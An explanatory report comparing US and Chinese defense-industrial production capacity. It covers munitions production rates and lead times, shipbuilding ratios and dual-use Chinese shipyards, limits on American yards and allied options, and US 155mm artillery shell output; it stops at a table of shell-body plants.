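# Defense-industrial production capacity gaps between the United States and China

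## What production capacity is and how a gap is measured

Defense-industrial production capacity is the largest number of weapons a country's factories could make in a year with their existing plant, workers and supplies. It matters most in a long war, when armies use weapons faster than peacetime factories replace them. American analysts now measure it chiefly against China. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Liza Tobin (2025) described manufacturing as China's key strategic advantage, which positions it to outproduce the United States in a long war. The number of factory robots in each country gives a rough idea of the difference in manufacturing scale. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports in *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* that China had 2,027,200 in operation in 2024, compared with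 393,700 in the United States.

Whether a country that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) but trails in factories could turn its lead into weapons, and how soon, depends on production rates and delays, both of which are easy to misread. The 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* confidently predicted that robot factories would multiply until the leader could make millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) calculates that once AI can do the work that people do, a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, so a two-year head start would mean four times the production. Denain and Rivière (2026) look at the years before that point in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* Software can be copied almost instantly, but robots have to be built in factories, and a new factory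 takes six to nine months in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries. The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because Binder also expects several years to pass before an economy's overall production first doubles.

### Stockpile, output, capacity and surge

A stockpile is the set of weapons a country holds ready for use. Output is what its factories make in a year, and capacity is the most they could make. Surge capacity is the highest rate the factories could reach by running extra shifts with existing tooling.

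These figures can differ widely, as they do for the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that American ships and submarines fire at targets on land. According to the Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years*, the military received 207 Tomahawks in a year, while industry could make roughly 600. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a CSIS analysis by Mark Cancian and Chris Park, puts recent production at under 200 a year and the manufacturer's goal at more than 1,000. The annual figure could therefore be about 200, 600 or 1,000, depending on whether it measures actual output, current capacity or planned output. The lowest figure reflects small orders more than limited factory capacity, because manufacturers build missiles to order and the Pentagon bought an average of only 86 Tomahawks a year over the past decade.

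Measuring production capacity always involves some judgment, unlike counting output. The U.S. Census Bureau collects capacity data from about 7,500 plants, according to its *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization FAQs*. Managers report their actual production, their full production capability and the production they could reach in a national emergency. Neither of the last two figures may be lower than actual production. The Pentagon's logistics agency co-sponsors the survey to assess whether industry could meet emergency demand. But managers may submit careful estimates, and a plant with several products bases its capacity figures on the most expensive one.

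"Surge" is looser still. Bryce Loidolt's *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production Surge* (2025) uses the word for any time-bound increase in production that stops short of mobilizing the civilian economy, which could include new machinery as well as extra shifts. Loidolt urges the Pentagon to settle on a definition.

Adding shifts raises output only if suppliers can deliver enough parts. If an assembly plant can build 1,000 missiles a year but the only supplier of rocket motors can deliver enough for 400, the capacity is 400 missiles a year. Loidolt recounts that after a 1982 mobilization exercise, Pentagon planners concluded that a six-month industrial surge would raise production negligibly, because components took too long to obtain, specialized equipment was scarce and some critical parts had only one maker. Reliance on single suppliers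 has persisted. A 2010s study of 35 important munitions found that 98 percent of the critical components in the lower tiers of the supply chain came from a single or sole source.

The American Enterprise Institute (2026) recommends judging a country's readiness to mobilize by several indicators rather than one score, because its economy, workforce, industry or political will could each be the bottleneck.

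### The three rates in Pentagon budget papers

American budget papers give outsiders more detail on individual weapons. *10 USC 2431* requires the Secretary of Defense to send Congress production rates for each major weapon along with the annual budget. The Department of Defense's *Financial Management Regulation* (2017) gives the working definitions in its instructions for Form P-21, which lays out production month by month.

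The minimum sustaining rate, the lowest of the three, keeps a production line open and its suppliers responsive. Production of some weapons stays near this rate for years. Loidolt notes that in 2022 the Javelin anti-tank missile needed combined orders from the Army, the other American services and foreign buyers to reach its minimum.

The next rate up is the economical rate, which budget officials write as "1-8-5", meaning one eight-hour shift a day, five days a week. That is 40 of the week's 168 hours, so the plant is idle more than three quarters of the time. If output depended only on hours, working around the clock would multiply it by about four. Production lines fall well short of that where suppliers cannot keep pace, and Cancian and Park warn that reaching the surge rate is slow and expensive even in existing buildings, because companies must first hire people and clear bottlenecks.

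The maximum rate, or surge rate, is the most a contractor can produce with its tooling. The Department of Defense lets contractors count both existing tooling and tooling planned in an earlier budget, so a maximum rate may include output from machines that nobody has installed yet. This could explain why estimates differ for the PAC-3 MSE, the newest interceptor for the Patriot air defense system. Cancian and Park give 2,000 a year as its surge rate with existing tooling and facilities. In CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, Jerry McGinn and A.J. Dilts give roughly 600 as the present capacity and 2,000 as a target for 2030. The lower figure is much safer for planning a war in the next two years.

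How much a line can increase output also depends on its current rate. A line running at its economical rate has some slack. The JASSM, a long-range, air-launched cruise missile, already appears to be in production at its surge rate, so any further increase will need new tools, new buildings or both.

### Lead time

Lead time is the number of months between the vote that provides the money and the delivery of the weapons. Cancian and Park divide it into three parts, using as an example the JASSMs in the budget for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The dates in the last column follow from their figures if the contract is signed on schedule.

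| Part | What happens | Months | Ends about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative lead time | The Pentagon negotiates and signs a contract | 6 | April 2027 |
| Production lead time | The manufacturer obtains parts and delivers the first missile | 36 | April 2030 |
| Full lot production time | The manufacturer delivers the rest of the year's order | 11 | March 2031 |

The first missile arrives three and a half years into the process, and the last after nearly four and a half. Few of those 36 months go into assembling any one missile. The order has to wait for components and for its turn, and the wait grows when demand exceeds what the contractor can handle or when the contractor builds missiles for allies in between.

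Even when the lead time for new missiles is long, missiles from earlier orders keep arriving. Because the Air Force has bought nearly 500 JASSMs a year for a decade, Cancian and Park expect its stock to recover within months to a year. Long lead times do the most harm where past orders were small, because few missiles are on the way when a war starts. Loidolt reaches a similar conclusion from the American response to the war in Ukraine, in which production rose fastest after 2022 for missiles the services had been buying before the war.

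Lead times are also measured from different starting points. One Pentagon regulation starts "procurement leadtime" at the signing of the contract in the instructions for one form and on October 1 in the instructions for the next. McGinn and Dilts of CSIS cite manufacturing lead times of 25 to 51 months for the most advanced missiles, which probably exclude the time needed to agree on a contract.

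In 2026 the Pentagon signed a series of framework agreements, which are multiyear understandings with manufacturers about future production rates. These give companies a reason to invest, but McGinn and Dilts stress that the agreements are not appropriations. Congress still has to approve the funding and the Pentagon has to sign contracts.

### Replacement time and doubling time

Two short formulas do most of the work in comparing cases. The first gives the time a country needs to replace the weapons it has used:

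replacement time = weapons used ÷ (annual output × share kept at home)

Suppose a country fires 1,000 missiles, makes 400 a year and sells half of that output to allies. It keeps 200 a year, so replacement takes 1,000 ÷ 200 = 5 years. If it kept every missile, replacement would take 2.5 years at the same production rate. The share kept at home matters in practice because about half of current PAC-3 MSE deliveries go to allies and partners.

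In *Industrial Mobilization*, Cancian (2020) used replacement time to assess the whole defense industry, calculating how long it would need to replace entire inventories at both the 1-8-5 rate and the maximum rate. The 2026 analysis by Cancian and Park covers only the missiles fired at Iran. Replacing them is a much smaller task, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

The formula assumes constant output. If the imaginary country raises production by 200 missiles a year, from 400 to 600, 800 and then 1,000, it keeps 900 in the first three years and reaches the full 1,000 in about 3.2 years. If its production line had closed and needed two years to restart, the original five years would become seven. The formula also assumes that nobody fires any more missiles in the meantime.

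The second formula measures how fast output is growing. If output doubles every D years, then after t years it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power t/D. Solving for D gives:

doubling time = period × ln 2 ÷ ln(final output ÷ initial output)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. A factory that goes from 1,000 drones a year to 8,000 in three years has a doubling time of 3 × 0.693 ÷ 2.079, or one year, which matches its three doublings in three years. Growth from 1,000 to 3,000 in two years gives a doubling time of 2 × 0.693 ÷ 1.099, or about 1.26 years (15 months).

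The doubling time is very sensitive to the starting figure, which is often the least certain number. If the first factory had actually made 500 drones at the start, its doubling time would be nine months instead of twelve. Production that starts small can also double quickly while adding relatively few units. Denain and Rivière estimate that production of humanoid robots doubled every six months to reach about 16,000 in 2025, while production of robotic arms, at about 570,000, was doubling only every eight years. On those trends, the arm makers still added more machines in the last year, about 46,000 compared with 12,000.

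The same arithmetic qualifies Binder's point about head starts. Output that doubles every year does quadruple in two years, but a country that started with a fifth of its rival's output would then still have only four fifths of it. Catching up would take about 2.3 years in total, even if the rival's output did not grow. If output doubles every three years instead, a two-year head start multiplies it by only 1.6.

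### Why ratios between countries mislead

Many of the best-known ratios used to describe the production gap compare unlike things. The often-quoted figure of 232 to 1 for Chinese over American shipbuilding capacity is based on tonnage and is a poor measure of warship capacity. Drone counts have the same weakness, because a small quadcopter and the American LUCAS, a $55,000 attack drone with a range of 500 miles, each count as one drone.

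Mixing capacity with output distorts a comparison just as much. A rival that made 600 cruise missiles a year would be ahead of American deliveries of about 200 Tomahawks by three to one, level with American capacity, and behind the manufacturer's goal.

An article in the *Security and Strategy Journal* includes an outside estimate that the United States can produce 20,000 to 30,000 drones a year, alongside the Ukrainian government's announcement that Ukraine can make three million. Because the figures come from different kinds of sources and may cover quite different aircraft, the ratio between them, 100 or 150 to 1, is not a reliable measure of Ukraine's lead. The article also gives a figure of roughly 10,000 a month for Ukraine's drone losses, or 120,000 a year, which does not fit well with a capacity of three million. The two Ukrainian figures probably describe different stages of the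 war.

Planned production figures can also mislead, because they tend to be round, public and optimistic. The U.S. Navy wants 12 of its new hypersonic missiles a year, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that Lockheed Martin can currently build six or seven (DefenseScoop, 2026). Unlike the low Tomahawk figure, which small orders explain, this shortfall comes from manufacturing and quality control problems that a larger order would not fix.

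Some ratios are published without the numbers behind them. Seth Jones (2023), in *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base Is Not Prepared for a Possible Conflict with China*, wrote that China was acquiring advanced weapons and equipment five to six times faster than the United States, and attributed this to "some U.S. government estimates." The claim may be right, but readers cannot tell whether it refers to units, tonnage or money, and officials seeking a larger budget have a reason to prefer the higher estimate.

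### What each country reveals

The United States publishes an unusual amount of information about its weapons production. The Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, posts its budget documents online, as the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* explains. The P-21 forms among them list planned deliveries by month, with separate lines for foreign customers. Auditors' reports and company accounts provide more detail. The main missing figure is the size of the stockpile, which the Pentagon classifies. Outsiders estimate it from past purchases and press reports. *The American Military's Center of Gravity*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), uses low, medium and high estimates of the weapons used against Iran and calls its data "likely imperfect." Cancian and Park likewise give current inventories as ranges.

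China publishes no counterpart to the P-21. Outsiders can count its merchant ships, which are sold on an open market and recorded by brokers and registries, but for missiles and most other weapons they depend on American government estimates and indirect evidence such as satellite photographs of factories. This biases the comparison, because GAO auditors report publicly when an American missile line reaches half its target, while foreign estimates would probably still list a Chinese line with the same shortfall at its full estimated capacity.

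Ukraine and Russia fall in between. Ukrainian officials announce drone totals freely, but they are also seeking foreign money for their factories, and their totals are often what the factories could make rather than what the army received. Most public figures for Russian drone output come from Russia's opponents. Ukraine's air force counts the long-range drones that Russia launches, which provides a partial check on those figures, because over a long enough period Russia cannot launch more than it makes, buys or already holds.

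## Chinese and American shipyards

The 232-to-1 ratio of Chinese to American shipbuilding capacity comes from one slide by the U.S. Office of Naval Intelligence (ONI). The slide circulated online in 2023, and Trevithick's article *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China's 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity* reports that the Navy confirmed it was genuine. ONI put Chinese capacity at about 23.25 million gross tons and American capacity at less than 100,000, a ratio of at least 232. (The article misprints the Chinese figure as "23,250,000 million tons.") A Navy spokesperson told Trevithick that ONI used public sources to provide context and trends for a wider briefing on strategic competition, and did not intend the slide as a deep study of China's commercial shipbuilding.

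Merchant ships account for most of the tonnage on the slide. Gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume, which suits merchant ships because most of their volume is cargo space. Navies measure warships by displacement, which is weight. ONI's American figure appears to leave out warships. According to data from the French maritime industry association Gican and the naval directory Flottes de Combat, reported in *China built more than twice naval tonnage of US in 2024-25* (Ruitenberg, 2026), American yards built about 123,000 tons of combat ships a year in 2022–23, more than the slide's ceiling for all American shipbuilding. The units differ, but a total that included the Navy's shipbuilders could hardly be so low.

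ONI also estimated that naval work brings in over 70 percent of shipbuilding revenue in China and apparently 95 percent in the United States. Trevithick notes that the method is unclear. The Chinese share is also hard to believe, because the state-owned China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC), which builds most of the navy's ships, earned only 23 percent of its revenue from defense in 2023, according to *Ship Wars*, a CSIS study (Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs, 2025). Other Chinese yards build mostly merchant ships, so the national share should be lower still. Multiplying the slide's tonnage by its naval share does not give warship capacity, since 70 percent of 23.25 million tons is over 16 million tons, about eleven times the weight of China's entire fleet.

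### What 307 Chinese yards build

In CSIS's *Murky Waters*, Funaiole and colleagues surveyed the 307 Chinese shipyards active between 2019 and 2024. They combined a commercial ship database, ownership records and satellite images, using more than 4,500 shipbuilding records. They sorted the yards into four tiers by how closely each is tied to the military.

| Tier | Yards | Merchant ships, 2019–24 | Million gross tons | Share for foreign buyers |
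|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. CSSC yards known to build warships | 12 | 434 | 28.1 | 75% |
| 2. Other CSSC yards | 23 | 659 | 37.5 | 76% |
| 3. Yards of other state companies | 46 | 1,034 | 39.3 | 58% |
| 4. Private and foreign-owned yards | 226 | 2,325 | 59.3 | 71% |

The four tiers together averaged 27.4 million gross tons a year, more than the 23.25 million on ONI's slide. ONI's figure was therefore probably one year's output rather than capacity.

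China's 12 known warship yards built 28.1 million gross tons of merchant ships in six years, or about 4.7 million a year. That is about 47 times the American ceiling of 100,000 gross tons a year. This ratio is fairer than the figure of 232 times for judging how much dock space and labor China's navy could take over from merchant work at yards that already build warships.

Even so, it is a poor guide to how many destroyers or submarines those yards could build. A tanker is mostly empty steel tanks with an engine at one end. Much of the work on a destroyer goes into filling the hull with turbines, radars, missile launchers and cabling, and a nuclear submarine needs a reactor and a hull that withstands great pressure. Funaiole and colleagues cite an estimate that one aircraft carrier provides as much work as ten bulk carriers or supertankers. The difference in cost is larger. Unofficial estimates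 put China's third carrier at $6 billion to $8 billion, as much as 43 to 62 new supertankers at $130 million to $140 million each. Merchant shipbuilders partly account for such differences by using compensated gross tonnage, which adjusts for each ship's complexity as well as its size, as Katz explains in *Made In China 2025's Impact on Chinese Shipbuilding*, but ONI's slide used plain gross tonnage.

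The latest world shares show the problem with merchant ratios. *Charting a New Course*, Funaiole's July 2026 testimony to Congress, puts China's share of world shipbuilding output at over 53 percent in 2025 and the American share at 0.11 percent in 2024 and effectively zero in 2025. On those figures, China's lead was nearly 500 to 1 in 2024 and infinite a year later, although American yards were building warships throughout. China's industry ministry claims a slightly higher share of output in 2025, 56.1 percent, and 69 percent of new orders, according to EconoTimes' *China's Shipbuilding Lead Could Provide Capacity for Naval Growth* (2026). The output figures may differ because the ministry usually counts in deadweight tons, which measure how much a ship can carry.

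### Warships built and in service

Counting only warships reduces China's lead to about 2.4 to 1. Ruitenberg reports that Chinese yards built 636,208 tons of combat ships in 2024–25, compared with 270,509 tons in the United States. Measured by value, the lead was $43.5 billion to $26.8 billion, or 1.6 to 1. In 2022–23 the United States had been ahead, with 245,703 tons to China's 202,520.

A few large ships can dominate a two-year total, and China probably did not triple its naval shipbuilding capacity from one two-year period to the next. The 2024–25 figure also fits poorly with the fleet totals from the same source. China's fleet grew from 1.3 million to 1.44 million tons over those two years. If the navy had received all 636,000 tons, it would also have had to retire almost 500,000 tons, more than a third of the fleet it started with. The construction figure more likely includes ships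 that have not yet entered service. Adding the four years together reduces some of this distortion and gives China a lead of 1.6 to 1.

China also has more naval ships than the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *China Naval Modernization* (2024) cites a Pentagon count of over 370 Chinese "battle force" ships, which include supply ships and other auxiliaries, when the U.S. Navy had 296. The Pentagon expected China to have 435 ships by 2030, while Funaiole's more recent figure is roughly 425. The U.S. Navy projected 294 for itself.

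CSIS's *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup*, published in June 2024, counted 234 Chinese warships and 219 American ones, excluding support ships. The United States had more destroyers, 73 to 42, but 23 of China's had been launched in the previous ten years, compared with 11 of the American ones. China had also launched eight cruisers since 2017, while the United States had launched none.

| Measure | China | United States | China ÷ United States |
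|---|---|---|---|
| Yard capacity on ONI's slide (gross tons) | 23.25 million | under 100,000 | at least 232 |
| Merchant output of the 12 warship yards, against ONI's American ceiling (gross tons a year) | 4.7 million | under 100,000 | about 47 or more |
| Combat ships built, 2024–25 (tons) | 636,208 | 270,509 | 2.4 |
| Combat ships built, 2022–25 (tons) | 838,728 | 516,212 | 1.6 |
| Destroyers launched in the decade before CSIS's count | 23 | 11 | 2.1 |
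| Battle force ships, 2023–24 | over 370 | 296 | 1.25 |
| Fleet tonnage, January 2026 | 1.44 million | 3.11 million | 0.46 |
| Nuclear submarines, CSIS's count | 12 | 66 | 0.18 |

The ratios near 2 are the most useful for judging who can build more warships. However, they reflect recent peacetime output, and China probably has more room to build faster.

### How dual-use yards work

China's extra capacity comes from its dual-use yards, which build merchant ships and warships in the same place. Funaiole describes naval vessels being built alongside container ships at CSSC's large bases on Changxing Island in Shanghai and Longxue Island in Guangzhou, where they share steel and dry docks. CSIS's *In the Shadow of Warships* reports that the Jiangnan shipyard assembled China's third aircraft carrier in a dock that had earlier held a container ship for the French company CMA CGM.

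Sharing a yard with merchant shipbuilding makes each warship cheaper. Suppose a dock, its cranes and its permanent staff cost $100 million a year regardless of what the yard builds. The navy pays all of that if it is the only customer, but if merchant ships take up four fifths of the yard's time, the navy pays $20 million and the merchant customers pay the rest. At CSSC's yards, about three quarters of merchant tonnage goes to foreign buyers, including companies from Denmark, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Funaiole thinks their money probably helps pay the fixed costs of naval work, but nobody outside CSSC can trace the payments.

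Naval orders also help Chinese yards through the slumps that follow booms in merchant shipbuilding. Many yards around the world closed after the financial crisis of 2007–08, but Funaiole and colleagues write that naval contracts kept Chinese yards busy, so they still had workers and equipment when merchant orders returned. State subsidies also helped. One academic study that Funaiole cites estimates them at $91 billion between 2006 and 2013, nearly half of the industry's revenue in those years. Direct subsidies have since slowed, but the yards still benefit from discounted steel and cheap loans.

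Warships and merchant ships differ in design and construction, and Funaiole warns that building them together may make individual yards less efficient. A dock occupied by a tanker also can't be used for a destroyer. Most Chinese yards have full order books for the next three to four years, according to Katz, so in peacetime a sudden increase in naval work would delay commercial orders.

Katz also doubts that China got good value for its subsidies. One study found little statistical evidence that support for innovation had raised productivity or profits. An older estimate put the productivity of Chinese shipyard workers at 7 to 17 percent of the Japanese level. Chinese yards still buy many engines and propellers from abroad, and about 30 percent of the parts in China's first cruise liners were Chinese. Dependence on foreign parts is a smaller problem for surface warships. The Pentagon judged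 in 2018 that China could make nearly all of its own naval gas turbines, although many of its diesel submarines still use engines imported or made under foreign license.

### What limits American yards

The United States builds its major warships in very few shipyards. Only two can build nuclear-powered ships: General Dynamics Electric Boat in Connecticut and Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia. According to the Congressional Research Service, two others, Bath Iron Works in Maine and Ingalls Shipbuilding in Mississippi, have built every destroyer and cruiser the Navy has ordered since fiscal year 1985.

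With so few yards, one late ship can delay the next. The aircraft carrier *Doris Miller* has been delayed two years, to 2034. In *China Is Launching A New Aircraft Carrier Every 20 Months*, Kazianis (2026) blames a lack of assembly space at Newport News. A Navy official cited in *Future aircraft carrier Doris Miller delayed until 2034* (Ceder, 2026) pointed to delays on the carrier before it, the *Enterprise*. Both explanations can be true, because an unfinished carrier takes up space in the yard.

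The Chinese pace in Kazianis's title appears to be a forecast. The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon* (2025) reports that the Pentagon expects China to have nine carriers by 2035. China has three now, so it would have to add six in ten years, or one every 20 months, which is faster than it has built them so far.

The US Navy wants two Virginia-class attack submarines and one Columbia-class ballistic missile submarine a year. Its top officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, told Congress in May 2026 that the yards should reach that rate around 2032, according to Willett (2026), in *US Navy’s 'Sub Tsar' Unveils Four-Pillar Plan to Accelerate Submarine Deliveries*. Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who directs the submarine programs, is aiming for 2031 or earlier. He stresses that the two classes share shipyards, floor space and workers, so extra effort on one can slow the other.

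Recent deliveries have been better than those dates suggest. Gossrow (2026), in *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%*, reports that the Navy commissioned two Virginias in early 2026 and expected to receive two more around the end of the year, which would make four deliveries in 14 months. Those four deliveries would not establish a steady rate, and the Navy has 44 more Virginias under construction or planned, which would take 22 years even at two a year.

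The workforce has grown more clearly than output. Submarine construction took nearly 29 million hours of labor in 2026, up from 22 million the year before, but output may not have risen as much because new workers are usually slower than experienced ones. Hiring is also hard. In 2023, Carlos Del Toro, then Secretary of the Navy, complained that with unemployment below 4 percent, shipyards struggled to find workers just as restaurants did.

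About 27,000 suppliers make parts for the submarines. Gaucher has cut the time to certify a supplier by up to 60 percent in some areas and wants other yards to assemble more of each submarine, so that Electric Boat and Newport News can focus on joining the sections and testing the result. Ingalls is trying something similar with destroyers. Seapower's *Ingalls Shipbuilding Erects First Grand Blocks Built by Distributed Shipbuilding Partners* (2026), a company press release, describes the first large hull sections from two partner yards on the Gulf Coast.

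Design changes can set back a shipbuilding program as much as a shortage of workers, as they did with the Navy's most recent frigate. In April 2020 the Navy hired Fincantieri Marinette Marine, a Wisconsin shipbuilder, to build the Constellation class from an existing French-Italian design, with at least 20 ships planned. American requirements for surviving battle damage then forced extensive structural changes, and delivery of the first ship slipped from 2026 to 2029, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Navy cuts Constellation frigate program*. That ship was only about 12 percent complete in November 2025, when the Navy cut the class to two ships at most. The Navy began fiscal year 2026 with no frigates in service, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Constellation (FFG-62) and FF(X) Class Frigate Programs* (2026).

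The Navy is now basing a new frigate, the FF(X), on a Coast Guard cutter that Ingalls has already built. It wants to launch the first one by 2028, but the ship will enter service later because it must still be finished and tested after launch. The Navy first spoke of 50 to 65 ships, while *FF(X): Φρεγάτες τύπου «cutter» θέλει το πολεμικό ναυτικό των ΗΠΑ* (Δημητράτος, 2026) gives a newer figure of 79 by the 2060s. Gaucher has also tightened control over submarine designs and now personally approves any significant change.

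Even simple ships take years to build. In July 2026 the Navy gave TOTE a $2.2 billion contract to manage construction of its new medium landing ships. The first is due in the fall of 2029, a little over three years later (Giangreco 2026, *Navy awards TOTE $2.2 billion to manage Medium Landing Ships project*). China does not publish its shipbuilding plans, so it is hard to compare the two countries' lead times from contract to delivery.

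Money is a less immediate limit. According to Reisener (2026), in *FY 2027 Shipbuilding Plan Provides Stark Assessment, but Questions Remain*, the White House requested $65.8 billion for naval shipbuilding in fiscal year 2027 and had recently removed John Phelan, Del Toro's successor, largely out of frustration with slow progress. More funding can pay for higher wages and new docks, but those take years to produce ships.

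### Allied yards and the Maritime Action Plan

In its Maritime Action Plan of February 2026, the White House acknowledged that the United States cannot expand domestic shipbuilding as fast as its national priorities require. The plan gives a larger role to South Korea and Japan. Funaiole reports that the two countries produce 38 percent of the world's ships, down from 58 percent a decade ago. China builds hundreds of times as much merchant shipping as the United States, but only about 1.4 times as much as the United States, South Korea and Japan combined.

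In *The United States Can't Deter China Without Allied Shipyards*, Cronin and Glick argue that the plan is too cautious because it relies on allies only until American yards recover. They want a permanent network that could increase production in a crisis and repair damaged ships across the Indo-Pacific. In testimony, Funaiole also favors closer work with allies, but advises against trying to match China ship for ship. Funaiole recommends investing in specialized vessels such as icebreakers and gas carriers, and offering multiyear orders so that foreign companies will risk their money.

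South Korean companies have already begun investing. Hanwha bought the Philly Shipyard in Philadelphia for $100 million in 2024 and has announced a $5 billion expansion. In July 2026 the yard won a $2 billion contract for two missile-tracking ships (Barrett, 2026, *Hanwha Philly Shipyard awarded $2 billion to build 2 missile-tracking vessels*). Such investment brings Korean methods and money to the United States, but the yard still has to find American workers and suppliers.

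Building the ships in Korea or Japan would avoid that problem but create a political one. American law restricts building Navy ships abroad. The president can waive the restriction, but the Senate Armed Services Committee wants to remove that power, according to *Congress seeks to limit US Navy vessels built in foreign shipyards* (Barrett, 2026). Analysts interviewed in *Why the US Navy must look to allies* (Choi, 2026) consider outsourcing necessary but expect a backlash.

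Korean and Japanese yards lie within range of Chinese missiles, and *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup* cautions that American planners cannot control whether either country would join a war. Allied yards are therefore most valuable before a war, when they can reduce the maintenance backlog and build support ships.

### Merchant yards in a long war

China's merchant yards would matter little in the first weeks of a war, because neither country can build a destroyer in that time. Their first contribution would probably be repair. ONI noted on its slide that more than 50 Chinese dry docks could physically hold an aircraft carrier. Katz expects merchant yards to take over simpler naval maintenance, which would free the warship yards for the difficult work. Repairing damaged radars and missile launchers, however, requires specialists and spare parts that a tanker yard does not have.

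The U.S. Navy has much less repair capacity. In late 2022, 18 of its 50 attack submarines (36 percent) were in maintenance or waiting for it, compared with the Navy's target of 20 percent. The Government Accountability Office warned in 2021 that the Navy had not needed to repair several battle-damaged ships in quick succession since World War II. Gossrow reports that total submarine maintenance delays fell from 1,400 days in fiscal year 2024 to 500 in 2026. That helps, but the gain came from clearing a peacetime backlog, and combat would damage many ships at once.

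China could also convert merchant ships fairly quickly. Since 2015, Chinese rules have required new civilian ships to meet some military standards. Katz suggests that merchant yards could fit cargo ships with containerized missile launchers or build small missile boats, but might not be able to build China's main destroyer types. Converted cargo ships would add launchers at low cost, though most would lack the radars, air defenses and damage control of a warship.

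Sealift, the transport of troops and supplies by sea, may be the most important use of China's shipbuilding capacity in a war over Taiwan. By October 2023, Chinese yards had orders to deliver as many as 200 roll-on/roll-off ships, which vehicles can drive on and off, by 2026. Many of these ships are for commercial operators, so China could use only some of them. Loaded transports would also be obvious targets for American submarines.

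The American advantage in quality is clearest in submarines. CSIS counted 66 American nuclear submarines and 12 Chinese ones in 2024. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Navy faces growing shipbuilding and fleet expansion challenge* puts the American total at about 71 at the end of 2025. China also has 46 modern conventional submarines, which have less range and stealth but can operate close to home. CSIS attributes the American lead to decades of earlier construction and sees no lasting advantage in production, so the lead could shrink if American yards miss their targets.

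The United States had about 9,900 vertical launch cells, the tubes from which warships fire missiles, compared with 4,200 in the Chinese fleet. CSIS projected in 2024 that China would have more by 2027 if the trend continued. China would have had to add 5,700 cells in about three years to match an unchanged American fleet, and it would take about 47 American cruisers to carry that many. The retirement of old American cruisers narrows the gap, but 2027 still looks too early. Much of the remaining American advantage in tonnage comes from aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships, whose value against a navy with many long-range missiles is disputed. ONI has judged the design and materials of Chinese ships comparable to those of American ships in many cases, although the U.S. Navy has far more combat experience.

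Fleet size would matter more as losses accumulated. In one set of war games cited by CSIS, China lost 52 major surface warships and the United States lost between 7 and 20, yet China still had more surface warships left. To replace those 52 ships, China would rely mainly on the 12 yards that already build such warships, and the work would take years even if those yards stopped all merchant work.

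War would free much of the space in Chinese shipyards, since foreign customers would probably cancel orders or stop paying. But the yards would also lose the revenue that helps support them and access to some of the foreign engines they use. CSSC has moved several of its largest yards onto a few huge bases, which makes them more efficient and saves money in peacetime. In a war, however, American missiles could strike much of China's repair and replacement capacity by hitting those few sites.

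## Artillery shells and other weapons sent to Ukraine

The war in Ukraine tested Western weapons factories four years before the war with Iran did. The most useful evidence concerns the 155 mm artillery shell, the standard round for the howitzers (long-range guns) of the United States and its NATO allies. The basic version is a forged steel body filled with explosive, with no engine or guidance system, and the American M107 model dates from 1958. Output of such a simple, long-established weapon should have been among the easiest to increase quickly when demand rose.

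### American shell production

In July 2026 the Department of War Office of Inspector General published *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026), a review of the effort to expand production. Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, reports its finding that more than 3.6 million shells left American stocks after the war began. The United States gave Ukraine more than three million, sold nearly 218,000 to foreign customers and used 111,000 in training and tests. American factories cannot have kept up, because even at 40,000 shells a month, the highest rate the Army reported in this period, they would have made fewer than two million in the four years to March 2026.

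The Army spent $4.5 billion on producing 155mm shells between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026). Monthly output rose from about 14,000 shells before the invasion to more than 28,000 in 2023, according to Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*, and to 40,000 by the summer of 2024. Minadeo (2025), in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls, 100,000 per month mark delayed*, found that the Army was still making 40,000 a month a year later and had again postponed its main target.

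| Date | Shells a month | Next target |
|---|---|---|
| Before the invasion | about 14,000 | – |
| Early 2024 | over 28,000 (in 2023) | 70,000–80,000 by the end of 2024 |
| Summer 2024 | 40,000 | 100,000 by December 2025 |
| July 2025 | 40,000 | 100,000 by mid-2026 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | 100,000, partly from suppliers due by December 2028 |

The Pentagon's industrial plan had set an earlier date, October 2025, for reaching 100,000 shells a month. In June 2025 the Army's armaments chief expected the service to make more than a million shells in 2026, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). At the March rate, the year's total would be 432,000.

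### Where the increase stalled

One plant forges and finishes the steel body of an artillery shell. According to an Army notice reproduced by SamSearch, the body of the current M795 shell is about 30 inches long, weighs about 75 pounds and has a metal band welded around it near the base. Workers coat and paint the body inside and out, screw a lifting plug into the nose and ship it to a second plant, which pours in melted explosive and packs the shell. To fire it, a gun crew replaces the plug with a fuze, which sets off the explosive, and loads a separate propellant charge behind the shell.

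In March 2026, the supply of steel shell bodies was delaying the increase in 155mm ammunition production. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the inspectors' figures for each plant.

| Plant | Planned bodies a month | Made in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
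| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

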